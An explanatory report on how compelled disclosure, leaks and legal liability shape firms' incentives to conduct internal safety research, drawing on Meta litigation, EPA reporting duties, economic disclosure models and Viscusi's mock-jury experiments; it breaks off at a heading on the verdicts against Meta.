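# How compelled disclosure of internal safety research affects firms' incentives to study harms

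## How can a firm's internal safety research be forced into the open?

Internal safety research is any study, test or analysis a firm does on the harm its own products may cause. Examples include a drug company's trial of its own medicine, a social media company's survey of how its app affects teenagers, and an AI developer's test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Much of this work never leaves the firm. Some gets out through compelled disclosure, which means the law requires its release to a court, a regulator or the public. Some gets out because an employee leaks it, and "exposure" here refers to both leaks and compelled disclosure.

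Lawmakers and judges want firms to look for harms, since the firm usually has the data, the engineers and the first chance to fix the product. They also want firms to disclose what they find. These goals conflict because a manager who expects to have to disclose has a reason to limit research, since a study that turns out badly may reduce sales, draw a fine or be used as evidence at trial. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that if disclosure duties discourage research enough, the duties become "largely self-defeating" because firms will have little left to disclose. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found in 2026 that Meta had failed to protect young users, and the company's own surveys and studies were part of the evidence. Eberly, in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, warned that AI companies might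 now become less willing to study how chatbots affect their users.

How large the chill is in practice is a question of fact, and the answer probably depends on how the research gets out.

### The routes out of the firm

The best-known route is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery* of the rules for US federal courts lets a party demand any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A firm's research into whether its product causes harm will nearly always be relevant to a suit by people who say the product harmed them. Families, school districts and more than 40 state attorneys general have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. According to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), the documents released so far in that litigation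 include Meta's forecast, which proved accurate, that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional "take a break" feature.

Many agencies can compel a company to disclose information without suing it first. They can issue a subpoena, which is a binding demand for documents or testimony, or order the company to answer written questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026).

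Unlike both of these routes, a standing duty to report applies without anyone having to ask. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "immediately" when it obtains information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk. EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. The agency received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*.

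Some laws go further and require publication of test results, good or bad. Sponsors of many clinical trials in the US must post summary results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. Possible consequences of failing to do so include substantial fines, withheld grants and criminal proceedings (Zarin, 2016). The standard deadline is one year after the trial's primary completion date, according to National Library of Medicine guidance.

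No law compels a leak, but a leak puts the firm in much the same position as compelled disclosure would. Hughes and Swift reported in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg asked senior managers in September 2021, when leaked Facebook research was being widely reported, whether the company should stop studying mental health harms to its users. Employees can also go to a legislature. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn gave the Senate Judiciary Committee written answers about an allegation that Meta had erased data on child grooming in virtual reality.

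### How the routes differ

The ways of forcing disclosure differ in who reads the research. When a firm files a toxicity result under section 8(e), EPA screens it and then posts it on a public website, minus whatever the firm claims as confidential business information. A document surrendered in discovery goes first to the opposing party, who has the most reason to use it against the firm. The public may see it much later, when a lawyer files it or shows it to a jury. Lawyers for 29 states did this in a federal trial in Oakland in August 2026, with internal Meta documents that the states say showed the company knew few teenagers were adopting its safety tools (MLex 2026). A study subpoenaed by an agency may go no further than the agency. Firms have different reasons to fear each audience, since customers can leave, regulators can restrict the product, and plaintiffs can collect damages.

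The routes also differ in whether the duty covers only what the firm already knows or obliges it to find out. Discovery reaches only documents that exist, and section 8(e) is nearly as limited. In *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, its published answers to companies, EPA explains that it does not mean the duty to compel searches for information. However, a firm "knows" whatever a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know, and deliberate avoidance is no excuse. That rule is sensible but must be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to show what a prudent firm would have learned from a test that nobody carried out. The limit seems to matter in practice, since a firm that tests nothing mostly has nothing to report. According to EPA's own paperwork, nearly all section 8(e) reports come from large and medium-sized companies, chiefly because they have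 the money for toxicity testing, and the burden on most small firms is "effectively zero".

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes close to requiring companies to study harms, rather than only to report studies they have already done. Major platforms must assess the risks they pose every year, including risks to minors, and publish the results, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* describes. A platform can't comply by avoiding research, though it can try to comply with a thin assessment. Chapman and Steinberg compared Meta's and TikTok's published assessments with internal files that US lawsuits had brought out. The assessments mostly listed safety features and gave no figures on whether they worked. The internal files had those figures, and showed that several of the main tools had each been adopted by fewer than 2% of minors. The companies had therefore done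 research on this point that the European public did not get. The European Commission can act against a poor assessment, and in February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act over addictive design, including in its risk assessment.

Disclosure rules also differ in what the recipient may do with the information. EPA uses section 8(e) notices to set priorities, write rules that require more testing and regulate chemicals. A plaintiff uses an internal study to show that the firm knew of the danger, which matters a great deal under knowledge-based liability, where guilt or the size of the penalty depends on what the firm knew. Lawmakers can reduce the firm's legal risk with a use limit, a rule that information a firm hands over cannot be used to penalise or sue it, or can be used only in stated ways. Discovery does not give the firm this protection against the opposing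 party, which requests the documents to use them in the case.

### What a firm can keep back

Involving lawyers can close some of these routes. Attorney-client privilege lets clients withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Its modern form for US companies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had discovered that a subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, was paying foreign officials. The company's general counsel sent managers a confidential questionnaire, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court ruled that the privilege protected them. The justices reasoned that a lawyer cannot give sound advice without the facts, and that employees will not supply the facts if the other side can read whatever they write down.

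The government had argued that fear of liability was enough to make companies investigate themselves. The Court replied in a footnote that the "depth and quality" of such investigations would suffer. Like the worry about safety research, this is a claim about incentives, and the justices offered no data for it.

Attorney-client privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. Upjohn could withhold the questionnaires, but the tax authorities could still question the same employees and had already interviewed about 25 of them. By the same logic, a firm cannot make a finding about its product secret just by telling a lawyer about it. The firm must also prove that the privilege applies.

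Work-product protection, a separate rule, shields material prepared because a lawsuit is expected, and can cover work by consultants as well as lawyers. The Supreme Court justified it in 1947 by reasoning that without some privacy, much of what lawyers put on paper "would remain unwritten". It is weaker than privilege in one respect, because an opponent can obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and no way of getting the equivalent without undue hardship. A lawyer's own thoughts and theories get stronger protection. Guidance from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska (2010) notes that the rule may not cover documents a firm prepares in the ordinary course of business. Judges consider why and when someone created the document and how likely a lawsuit was. A routine product test therefore has a weaker claim to protection than a study that counsel commissions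 after the first complaint arrives.

The crime-fraud exception removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. Courts protect conversations between lawyers and clients partly so that lawyers can talk clients out of wrongdoing, and advice that furthers wrongdoing defeats that purpose. In October 2025, a D.C. Superior Court judge applied the exception to safety research in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Four documents from 2022 and 2023 recorded Meta researchers passing on lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work on teenagers, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits. The judge found probable cause, which is well short of a finding of wrongdoing. Two California courts reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege because they saw no sign that anyone had destroyed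 evidence, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) stresses. D.C.'s appeals court let the D.C. ruling stand in July. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), it held only that the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", so how far the exception applies to advice about research is still unsettled.

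### What a firm may do in response

The most direct way for a firm to respond to possible exposure is to stop studying the harm. This is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it, or being shown to have known it, would be damaging. A milder version is to narrow the question, for example by asking teenagers whether they enjoy a feature but not whether they sleep less. One of the four documents in the Washington case concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign studies of teenage mental health.

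A firm can also keep doing the research but run it through its lawyers, in the hope that privilege will protect it, or pay a university or consultancy to do it. Or it may write less down. The Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, treats this as everyday prudence and cites a guide for corporate lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some of that advice is harmless or even improves accuracy, such as telling employees to mark a guess as a guess. But filtering can also keep safety information from the company's own leaders. At the Oakland trial, the states showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical teen safety information on its way to Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram.

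Many firms may continue their research, either because they need it to run the product or because they judge ignorance to be the bigger legal risk. Some may do more, because a small, alarming study is a liability if an opponent will read it, and a larger, better-designed one might correct it. Reporting a hazard also raises questions that only more testing can answer. EPA says many companies have told it of steps they took in direct response to the data they submitted, including further toxicity or exposure studies. The companies were describing their own conduct to their regulator, and EPA gives no count of how many ran new studies, so this shows that the response occurs but little about how often.

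### Measuring research that did not happen

These responses should leave different traces. If a firm has stopped the research, its research staff and budgets shrink and proposals end without a report. If it has narrowed the question, successive drafts of the same survey will show what was removed. The federal court in California could check for altered research because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both survived. If the firm has moved work under lawyers, its privilege log, the list of withheld documents that a litigant must supply, should get longer. If people are writing less down, the firm produces fewer reports while headcount and spending hold steady. More rigorous work would show in sample sizes, control groups and a willingness to test the worst cases. Interpreting any of these signs requires a comparison, ideally with similar firms that escaped exposure, since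 companies also cut research because of layoffs or because they have their answer.

Outsiders rarely have such records, and a study that nobody began leaves no results to find. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, when disclosure is voluntary, consumers cannot tell whether a silent firm did no research or disliked what it found. When disclosure is mandatory, silence can only mean that the firm did no research, because the model assumes that every firm obeys the law. Real firms do not always obey it. EPA opened a voluntary audit programme for section 8(e) in 1991 and had reached settlements with 123 companies by 1996, which suggests that some previously silent firms had information they had not reported. The total of 25,222 notices includes those from the audit programme, so a jump in reports need not reflect any new research.

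Lawsuits also produce an unrepresentative sample of safety research. Lawyers can obtain only studies that exist, and only from firms that someone has sued. A competitor that never studied the same harm has no embarrassing documents to disclose, so it may look more innocent.

A firm's motives are even harder to uncover. In a passage that the Chamber quotes, the Los Angeles court allowed Meta's opponents to comment on the direction of its research and on what it left unpublished, but barred them from the privileged advice that may have prompted those choices. An observer could see a project end a month after a lawsuit began and never learn whether the lawsuit was the reason. An agency can at least require a firm to disclose what it has not done. In 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they test for harm to children. It asked what steps, "if any", they had taken, so a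 company that has taken none must say so.

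## Why might a duty to disclose make a firm study less?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who knows how good a product is, and can prove it at no cost, will reveal it even without a legal duty to disclose. Suppose ten firms sell products that are alike except for the harm they cause, which runs from 1 for the safest to 10 for the worst, and each firm knows its own number. If all ten keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 5.5. Firms 1 to 5 are safer than that, so they publish their numbers. The average among the remaining five is 8, so firms 6 and 7 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues with firm 8 and then firm 9, until buyers can work out that the one firm still silent is the worst.

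Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the firm has the information. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it breaks down when a silent firm may not have studied its product. Unstudied products are, as a group, only average in harmfulness, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent and ride "on the coattails" of the firms that did no research. Customers of AI companies have this problem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they publish, found that only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release. Silence from the other nine could mean that they ran no tests or that they got bad results.

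Buyers also have to be suspicious enough. In an experiment by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), sellers reported selectively, and buyers only partly allowed for this. Competition made sellers disclose more, but it also made buyers more trusting, which offset the gain. Merely describing the market as competitive was enough to make buyers more trusting. Similarly, in the model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), adding another informed party does not necessarily help the decision-maker when disclosure is costly.

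### What a study is worth to the firm

If unravelling fails, a law that forces firms to publish their results can make public some that they would otherwise withhold. The 2012 version of Polinsky and Shavell's model shows why such a law may also lead firms to produce fewer results.

Each firm in the model makes a different product and doesn't initially know how much harm the product causes, though everyone knows the possible levels of harm and their odds. The firm can pay for a study that reveals the harm exactly. Studies cost some firms more than others, and outsiders can't see a given firm's cost. The firm then sets a price, and people buy if the product is worth more to them than the price plus the harm they expect. A firm with a result can prove it, for instance by having an independent body vouch for the data, but a firm without one can't prove that it has none, because no auditor could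 be sure it wasn't hiding a study. The government can find out whether a firm has a result, since it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Polinsky and Shavell admit that these last two assumptions are in some tension.

When disclosure is mandatory, a firm that studies its product has to publish whatever it finds. The firm still gains a little on average, because it can charge more if the product turns out safe and cut the price if it doesn't. If the firm skips the study, buyers infer from its silence that it doesn't know how harmful the product is, so they assume average harm.

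A duty to disclose discourages research partly because it forces a firm to publish bad results. When disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good results and hide bad ones, so a study carries much less risk. Voluntary disclosure also gives firms a reason to do studies, because buyers suspect every silent firm of hiding something, and even firms that never looked lose sales. A duty to disclose removes that suspicion, so a firm no longer loses sales by not looking.

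### A worked example

Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and the harm is either 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. If buyers expect a harm of H, the firm's most profitable price is (1 − H)/2. The fraction of buyers who purchase at that price is also (1 − H)/2, so the firm's profit is ((1 − H)/2)².

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that does no study faces buyers who expect a harm of 0.2, and it earns 0.4² = 0.16. A firm that does the study earns 0.25 if the harm is 0 and 0.09 if it is 0.4, which averages 0.17. The study raises the firm's average earnings by 0.01, so the firm will pay for it only if it costs less than that.

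If disclosure is voluntary instead, and half of all firms do the study, a quarter of all firms find a harm of 0.4 and keep quiet. The silent firms are then the half that did no study, with an average harm of 0.2, and the quarter that found a harm of 0.4. Buyers who work this out expect a harm of 0.267 from a silent firm, which earns about 0.134. A study has a one-in-two chance of finding good news, which lets the firm earn 0.25 instead, so the study is worth about 0.058 to the firm. It would be worth 0.045 if hardly any firms did the study and 0.08 if nearly all did, so in this example it is always worth at least four times as much to the firm as under mandatory disclosure.

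The study's value to society lies between its value to the firm under mandatory disclosure and under voluntary disclosure. In an ideal market, where the product sells at cost and every buyer learns the result, the study is worth 0.02, because more people buy the product if it is safe and fewer buy it if it is harmful. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm gains half that amount, as it always does in this model when demand is a straight line, because it captures only part of what buyers gain. It therefore skips worthwhile studies that cost between 0.01 and 0.02. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm gains nearly three times the study's value to society, so it runs studies that cost more than they are worth to society.

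Which rule is better overall also depends on what studies cost and on how many people buy the wrong thing because a firm kept quiet. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better, using two examples that differ only in how likely the lower of two levels of harm is. In both, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, the harm is 4 or 6, and a study costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half. If the lower harm has an 80% chance, the firms with cheap studies do them under either rule. Welfare is then higher under mandatory disclosure, at 0.79 against 0.70, because buyers see all the results. If the lower harm has only a 25% chance, a study is worth 0.175 to a firm under mandatory disclosure, so no firm does one. Under voluntary disclosure a study is worth 0.218, so the firms with cheap studies do them, and welfare is 0.163 against 0.15 under mandatory disclosure.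 Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a simple condition that separates the two cases.

In the second case, the only benefit of the additional studies is that some buyers learn a product is safer than they feared. Bad results stay hidden. Buyers do gain from this, but it is usually not what regulators are hoping for when they want firms to look for harms. This argument for voluntary disclosure is much weaker in a market where most of the important findings are bad news.

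Polinsky and Shavell note that the chilling effect would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, because a firm that must do a study can't avoid a bad result by skipping it. In that case, the government should require firms to disclose everything. But they doubt that regulators know enough to set the right amount of research for every product, and they give examples of how narrow testing requirements tend to be. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't make them test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. So the chilling effect still applies to whatever the required tests leave out, which may be a lot for a new kind of product.

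### Liability for the harm

The analysis so far assumes that the firm does not pay for the harm its product does. The results also hold under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, courts know the right level of care and every firm finds it cheaper to meet that standard than to pay damages, so no firm is ever liable and buyers bear the harm.

This conclusion depends on courts being very accurate and on firms choosing their level of care before they do the study. Because of that order, a bad result in the model can't raise the standard firms have to meet or serve as proof that they knew of a danger. Under knowledge-based liability, a bad result could do both, so a duty to disclose would probably discourage study more than the model predicts.

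Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers know they will be fully compensated, so they ignore the risk, and a duty to disclose makes no difference. The firm still wants to know the harm, because it is now a cost that affects what price to charge. Learning that the harm is high even has some benefit, since the firm then raises its price and fewer people buy. But strict liability does not create a strong incentive to do research in this model. In the worked example, leaving aside the cost of care, a study is worth 0.01 to a strictly liable firm under either disclosure rule, the same as under mandatory disclosure with no liability.

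Full compensation is a strong assumption. Daughety and Reinganum (2008), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, assume that injured buyers bear some of the loss, because they have legal costs and may struggle to prove what caused the injury. Buyers therefore still care about safety, and they can infer it from the price, because expected damages make a safe product and a dangerous one cost the firm different amounts. Mandatory disclosure may help when the firm bears little of the loss. When the firm bears most of the loss, a safe firm tends to reveal its safety by charging less and selling more, and mandatory disclosure then lowers welfare even if it is free. In this model, firms already know how safe their products are, so it doesn't directly show whether they would pay to find out.

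Polinsky and Shavell add that buyers may protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food. If the law denies compensation to careless buyers, a strictly liable firm has a reason to publish even bad news, because careful customers cost it less.

### Sellers who already suspect a problem

Earlier work was more favorable to mandatory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose, because voluntary disclosure gives them too much incentive to investigate, though buyers may not look for useful information at all unless they can keep it to themselves. The later model differs mostly in how much of the information's value the firm captures. Shavell's seller has all the bargaining power and so captures the full value of what it finds. A firm that charges everyone the same price captures only part of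 that value, so it investigates too little when it has to publish.

Both models assume that the seller initially knows no more than the buyer, but real firms often have some warning, such as complaints, early data or a worried engineer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to find out. If owners have to disclose the report, those with good reason to worry avoid the survey so that buyers can't tell them from other owners. Those with little reason to worry pay for a survey they don't need, to set themselves apart. This strategic ignorance is especially troubling because the sellers who avoid the study are the ones whose studies would be most useful.

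Owners commission more surveys when they can keep the report secret, but the extra surveys don't help if only a buyer who knows about the water can fix it, because owners won't pass on bad news. Mandatory disclosure is therefore the better rule in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model. Voluntary disclosure can be better in some circumstances, such as when the seller can make repairs before the sale. Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after the contract is signed. This gives the seller a stronger incentive to investigate than ordinary mandatory disclosure does, but a weaker one than voluntary disclosure.

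They also point out a practical limit on what voluntary disclosure could achieve. If a buyer asks whether a firm investigated and got bad news, and the law requires a truthful answer, the voluntary rule has become a mandatory one. The same must be true of any firm whose regulator can send it questions.

### Hidden trials

These models treat research as a single study, but a drug company can run several trials and publish the ones it likes. Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, examines how this selective publication affects the amount of research a company does when outsiders can't observe that amount. If doctors expect ten trials and see eight, they will assume that the other two went badly. The company then has to do more research than it would if everyone could watch, and it ends up disclosing all of it. The company is worse off, but society may gain from the additional research,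 and in that case a law requiring disclosure can do harm. Henry also finds cases in which the company does withhold evidence, and in those cases the law looks more attractive. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, go further with a different model, in which the person receiving the evidence is always better off not seeing it being gathered.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, apply this reasoning to two actual policies, a registry of the trials a company has started and a database of their results. In their model, a company can pay for a trial to test whether its drug is as good as a rival's. The trial either gives a clear answer or is inconclusive, and the company can hide a result but can't forge one.

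Their formulas are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that doctors think the drug has an even chance of matching its rival, that a trial has an even chance of giving a clear answer, and that profit is the square of the probability doctors give to the drug being as good. The company will then pay for a trial up to these limits:

| Rule | What doctors learn from a trial | Highest cost the company will pay |
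|---|---|---|
| No rule | Good results only | 0.188 to 0.222 |
| Compulsory registry | That it took place, and good results | 0.083 |
| Compulsory registry with results database | The full result | 0.125 |
| Voluntary results database, sceptical doctors | The full result | 0.375 |

The registry reduces research the most because it lets the company prove that it ran no trial. Doctors then have no reason to think less of the drug, so the company can safely skip the trial. Adding a database helps, because a company with an inconclusive trial can show that it isn't hiding a failure, but the most the company would spend on a trial is still lower than with no rule at all. A voluntary database encourages trials, because doctors who expect a trial and find nothing in the database assume the worst, and the company runs the trial to avoid that. These results assume that profits rise at an increasing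 rate as doctors' opinion of the drug improves. Otherwise, either compulsory scheme would stop every trial, even a free one.

The high figure for the voluntary database depends on doctors who expect a trial and draw inferences well. If they expect no trial, the company can skip it without penalty whenever it would cost more than 0.188. A busy doctor who reads only what is published won't penalise silence, which makes the voluntary database useless. Dahm and colleagues think this may well describe ordinary practice, and they give qualified support to compulsory registration combined with a database. This combination mostly deters trials of drugs that doctors already feel fairly sure about, including "seeding trials", which companies run more to influence prescribing than to learn anything. Trials of the most uncertain drugs still go ahead. This is perhaps the most useful result for a regulator,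 who can ask which studies a rule would stop as well as how many.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a company that reports one study publicly and may run others in private. If it is common knowledge how many more studies the company can run, it can prove that it is hiding nothing by running them all and publishing the results, even if those extra studies are designed to show nothing. If outsiders don't know how many it can run, the company can be less credible than it would be if it could promise to stop at one.

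### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a firm that learns its product is dangerous can only change the price. Suppose the firm in the worked example can also remove the harm for 0.10, and buyers can see that it has. The repair is too expensive to make without a study but worth making after a bad result. The value of the study then rises from 0.01 to 0.04 under mandatory disclosure. Under voluntary disclosure it is about 0.05, because some firms with bad news repair the product and others still hide it. The option to repair therefore nearly closes the gap between the two rules. This suggests that a duty to disclose should discourage studies least where a fix is cheap, and most where the harm comes from whatever makes the product profitable.

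Leaks also reduce a firm's incentive to study harms, even if the law doesn't change, because voluntary disclosure encourages research only if the firm can keep bad results secret. In the same example, with half of firms informed as before, the value of a study under voluntary disclosure falls from about 0.058 to 0.039 if half of all bad results leak.

The firm in these models is also a single decision-maker that studies a harm only when doing so is profitable. Actual firms employ researchers who chose the job because they wanted to learn about such harms, and who may do the work, or push for it, even when it is unprofitable. For a while, they might limit how much a duty to disclose reduces research. But they are also the people most likely to object when a manager cancels a project, and a manager who foresees that might not hire them.

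In nearly all the models, buyers are the only audience for a disclosure. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, adds a competitor. An AI developer finds that its system has a dangerous ability and can warn those who would have to defend against it. Such abilities are found more often in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that the developer is ahead, and the competitor may speed up its own research. The developers with the most valuable lead therefore warn least often. Ding assumes that the developer has already tested its system. If it knew beforehand that it would have to publish the results, the risk of alerting a competitor would be another reason not to test.

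Finally, firms choose how thoroughly to study a harm as well as whether to study it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model a study always finds the exact harm, whereas a real firm can pick a test that is likely to miss it. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, studies someone who picks the test in secret and can prove only certain things about the result. Suppose that a product has a 25% chance of being safe, and that the firm can prove only that a result puts the chance at 50% or more. If outsiders could see which test it chose, the firm in Escudé's example would choose a fairly demanding one, where a pass means an 80% chance that the product is safe. In secret it prefers an easier test, where a pass means only a 50% chance, because the product will pass half the time instead of about 31% of the time. Outsiders expect this and assume that every pass means only 50%. They end up knowing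 as much as the firm does, but the firm has learned less than it would have if its choice of test were visible. In Escudé's model, where research is free, the remedy is to give no credit for anything short of conclusive proof. The firm then chooses a test that settles the question, though few real safety tests can do that.

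## Do courts punish firms for having studied a harm?

No US law makes studying a harm an offence. A study can still hurt a firm badly in court when liability is based on what the firm knew, though how much depends on the kind of claim.

### Where knowledge enters the law

In a failure-to-warn case, the plaintiff has to show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn people adequately. An internal study that found the danger directly proves that the manufacturer knew. Without one, the plaintiff needs experts to argue about what a careful manufacturer would have known, which is slower and easier to contest.

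Deception claims depend on how a firm's public statements compare with the truth. The FTC can show deception without proving that the firm knew its statement was false. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers statements made "knowingly", but the state's courts also apply that word to a firm that would have discovered the error with reasonable diligence. A study helps the plaintiff in these cases too, because it can show that the statement was false and that the firm had reason to know it.

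A firm's knowledge of a risk matters most for punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish the defendant. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough for these damages; California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. Recklessness usually means something similar, going ahead despite a known risk, which a firm can hardly do if it doesn't know about the risk. California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it, so a study that stays with junior researchers is less dangerous to the firm than one that reaches the executives.

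The rules of evidence protect repairs more than studies. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, partly because firms might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Federal courts have generally not extended this protection to the tests and reports that led to the repair, although a firm might be just as afraid to investigate.

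### A rule that rewards not finding out

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The Act covers services directed to children and any other service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child. The FTC, which enforces the Act, has long told operators of general-audience services that they have no duty to investigate their visitors' ages.

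Suppose two photo-sharing apps have identical users, a tenth of them under 13. The first app's owner builds software to estimate ages and identifies the children's accounts. It now has actual knowledge that these users are children, so it must get their parents' consent or stop collecting their data, and it risks civil penalties if it does neither. The second app's owner never checks, so it has no such duty and carries on as before, even though the children on its app face the same risk.

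Even an anonymous audience survey carries some risk, because the FTC considers evidence about who uses a service when deciding whether the service is directed to children. Lawyers also dispute whether a general estimate of the number of children gives an operator actual knowledge, or whether the operator must know that a particular user is a child.

Operators can't always avoid learning that a user is a child, because the child may enter a true birth date or a parent may complain. Lawmakers can also broaden what counts as knowledge. California's consumer privacy law treats a business that "willfully disregards" a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it, and US senators have proposed extending COPPA to knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances".

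### Viscusi's mock jurors

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people severely burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The plaintiffs' evidence included a company memo that put the benefit of preventing deaths from fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that jurors in such cases were punishing companies for having done the calculation at all.

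To test this, Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave 489 jury-eligible people a written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, a safer design would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths. Participants learned that a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the design. They then read standard jury instructions and decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much.

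Each participant read only one version. The versions differed in whether the company had weighed the cost against the lives at stake, and in what value it had put on a life. Viscusi (2002) ran a sequel with 206 more people. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, brings the results together:

| What the company had done | Jurors favouring punitive damages | Median award |
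|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | No change | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, plus an account of how similar studies had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors wanted to punish the company about as often whether or not it had done an analysis, but they awarded much more if it had. The largest awards were against the company that valued a life at $3 million, the figure federal car-safety regulators used at the time. Viscusi attributes this to jurors treating the company's figure as an anchor and going above it to make their point. According to the abstract of the original paper, analysis also made punitive awards more frequent, but the later summary shows little evidence of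 that.

These results only partly reflect how jurors respond to a company having studied a harm. Even the company that did no analysis "thought there might be some risk", and 85% of jurors wanted to punish it. The analysis added a price on human life and a decision not to pay it. A survey that finds an app reduces teenagers' sleep doesn't put a price on life, so it may not provoke jurors as much. The last row of the table suggests that a company can undo most of the damage with jurors by explaining what its studies are for.

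Viscusi attributed the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an accident as more predictable after it happens than it was before. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the findings for the sake of argument but doubted this explanation. Every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight can't easily account for differences between the versions. MacCoun suggested that jurors and economists may disagree about whether it is moral to trade lives against money. If so, jurors object to what the company decided, and a firm that studies a danger and then fixes it should have much less to fear.

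Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, made a broader attack on the mock-jury research programme that includes Viscusi's work. Exxon paid for much of the programme and cited the research in its appeal against punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Vidmar objected that the mock trials were very short and left out the defendant's arguments. Real juries rarely award punitive damages. In Florida's state courts, they did so about 23 times a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those cases, or fewer than two a year, concerned defective products. According to Vidmar, Feigenson's more sympathetic review, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, said that many of the findings fitted other research but that the presentation was slanted.

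Courts also tend to reduce or overturn real awards. The trial judge cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion. *Corporate Risk Analysis* also covers a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler, which had weighed the cost of a stronger door latch, 50 cents per vehicle plus tooling. A federal appeals court threw out that award in 2001.

GM's analysis was also poor. Viscusi calculates that with a standard economic value for a life, moving the fuel tank would have been worth $77 per car, about nine times its cost. The jury therefore had good reason to punish GM's decision, whatever it thought of risk analysis in general.

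Viscusi nevertheless argues that carmakers learned to avoid such analyses. A 315-page report on GM's faulty ignition switches, which caused at least 13 deaths, mentions no economic study of safety, and GM had told employees to avoid the word "defect". This is weak evidence of a chilling effect, since a company can neglect safety for many reasons. Avoiding the subject also didn't protect GM, which paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the defect and recalled 29 million vehicles for this and other faults. Viscusi accepts that ignoring a danger may cost a company more than dealing with it, but wants courts to bar plaintiffs from using a sound risk analysis against the company that made it.

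### The verdicts against Meta

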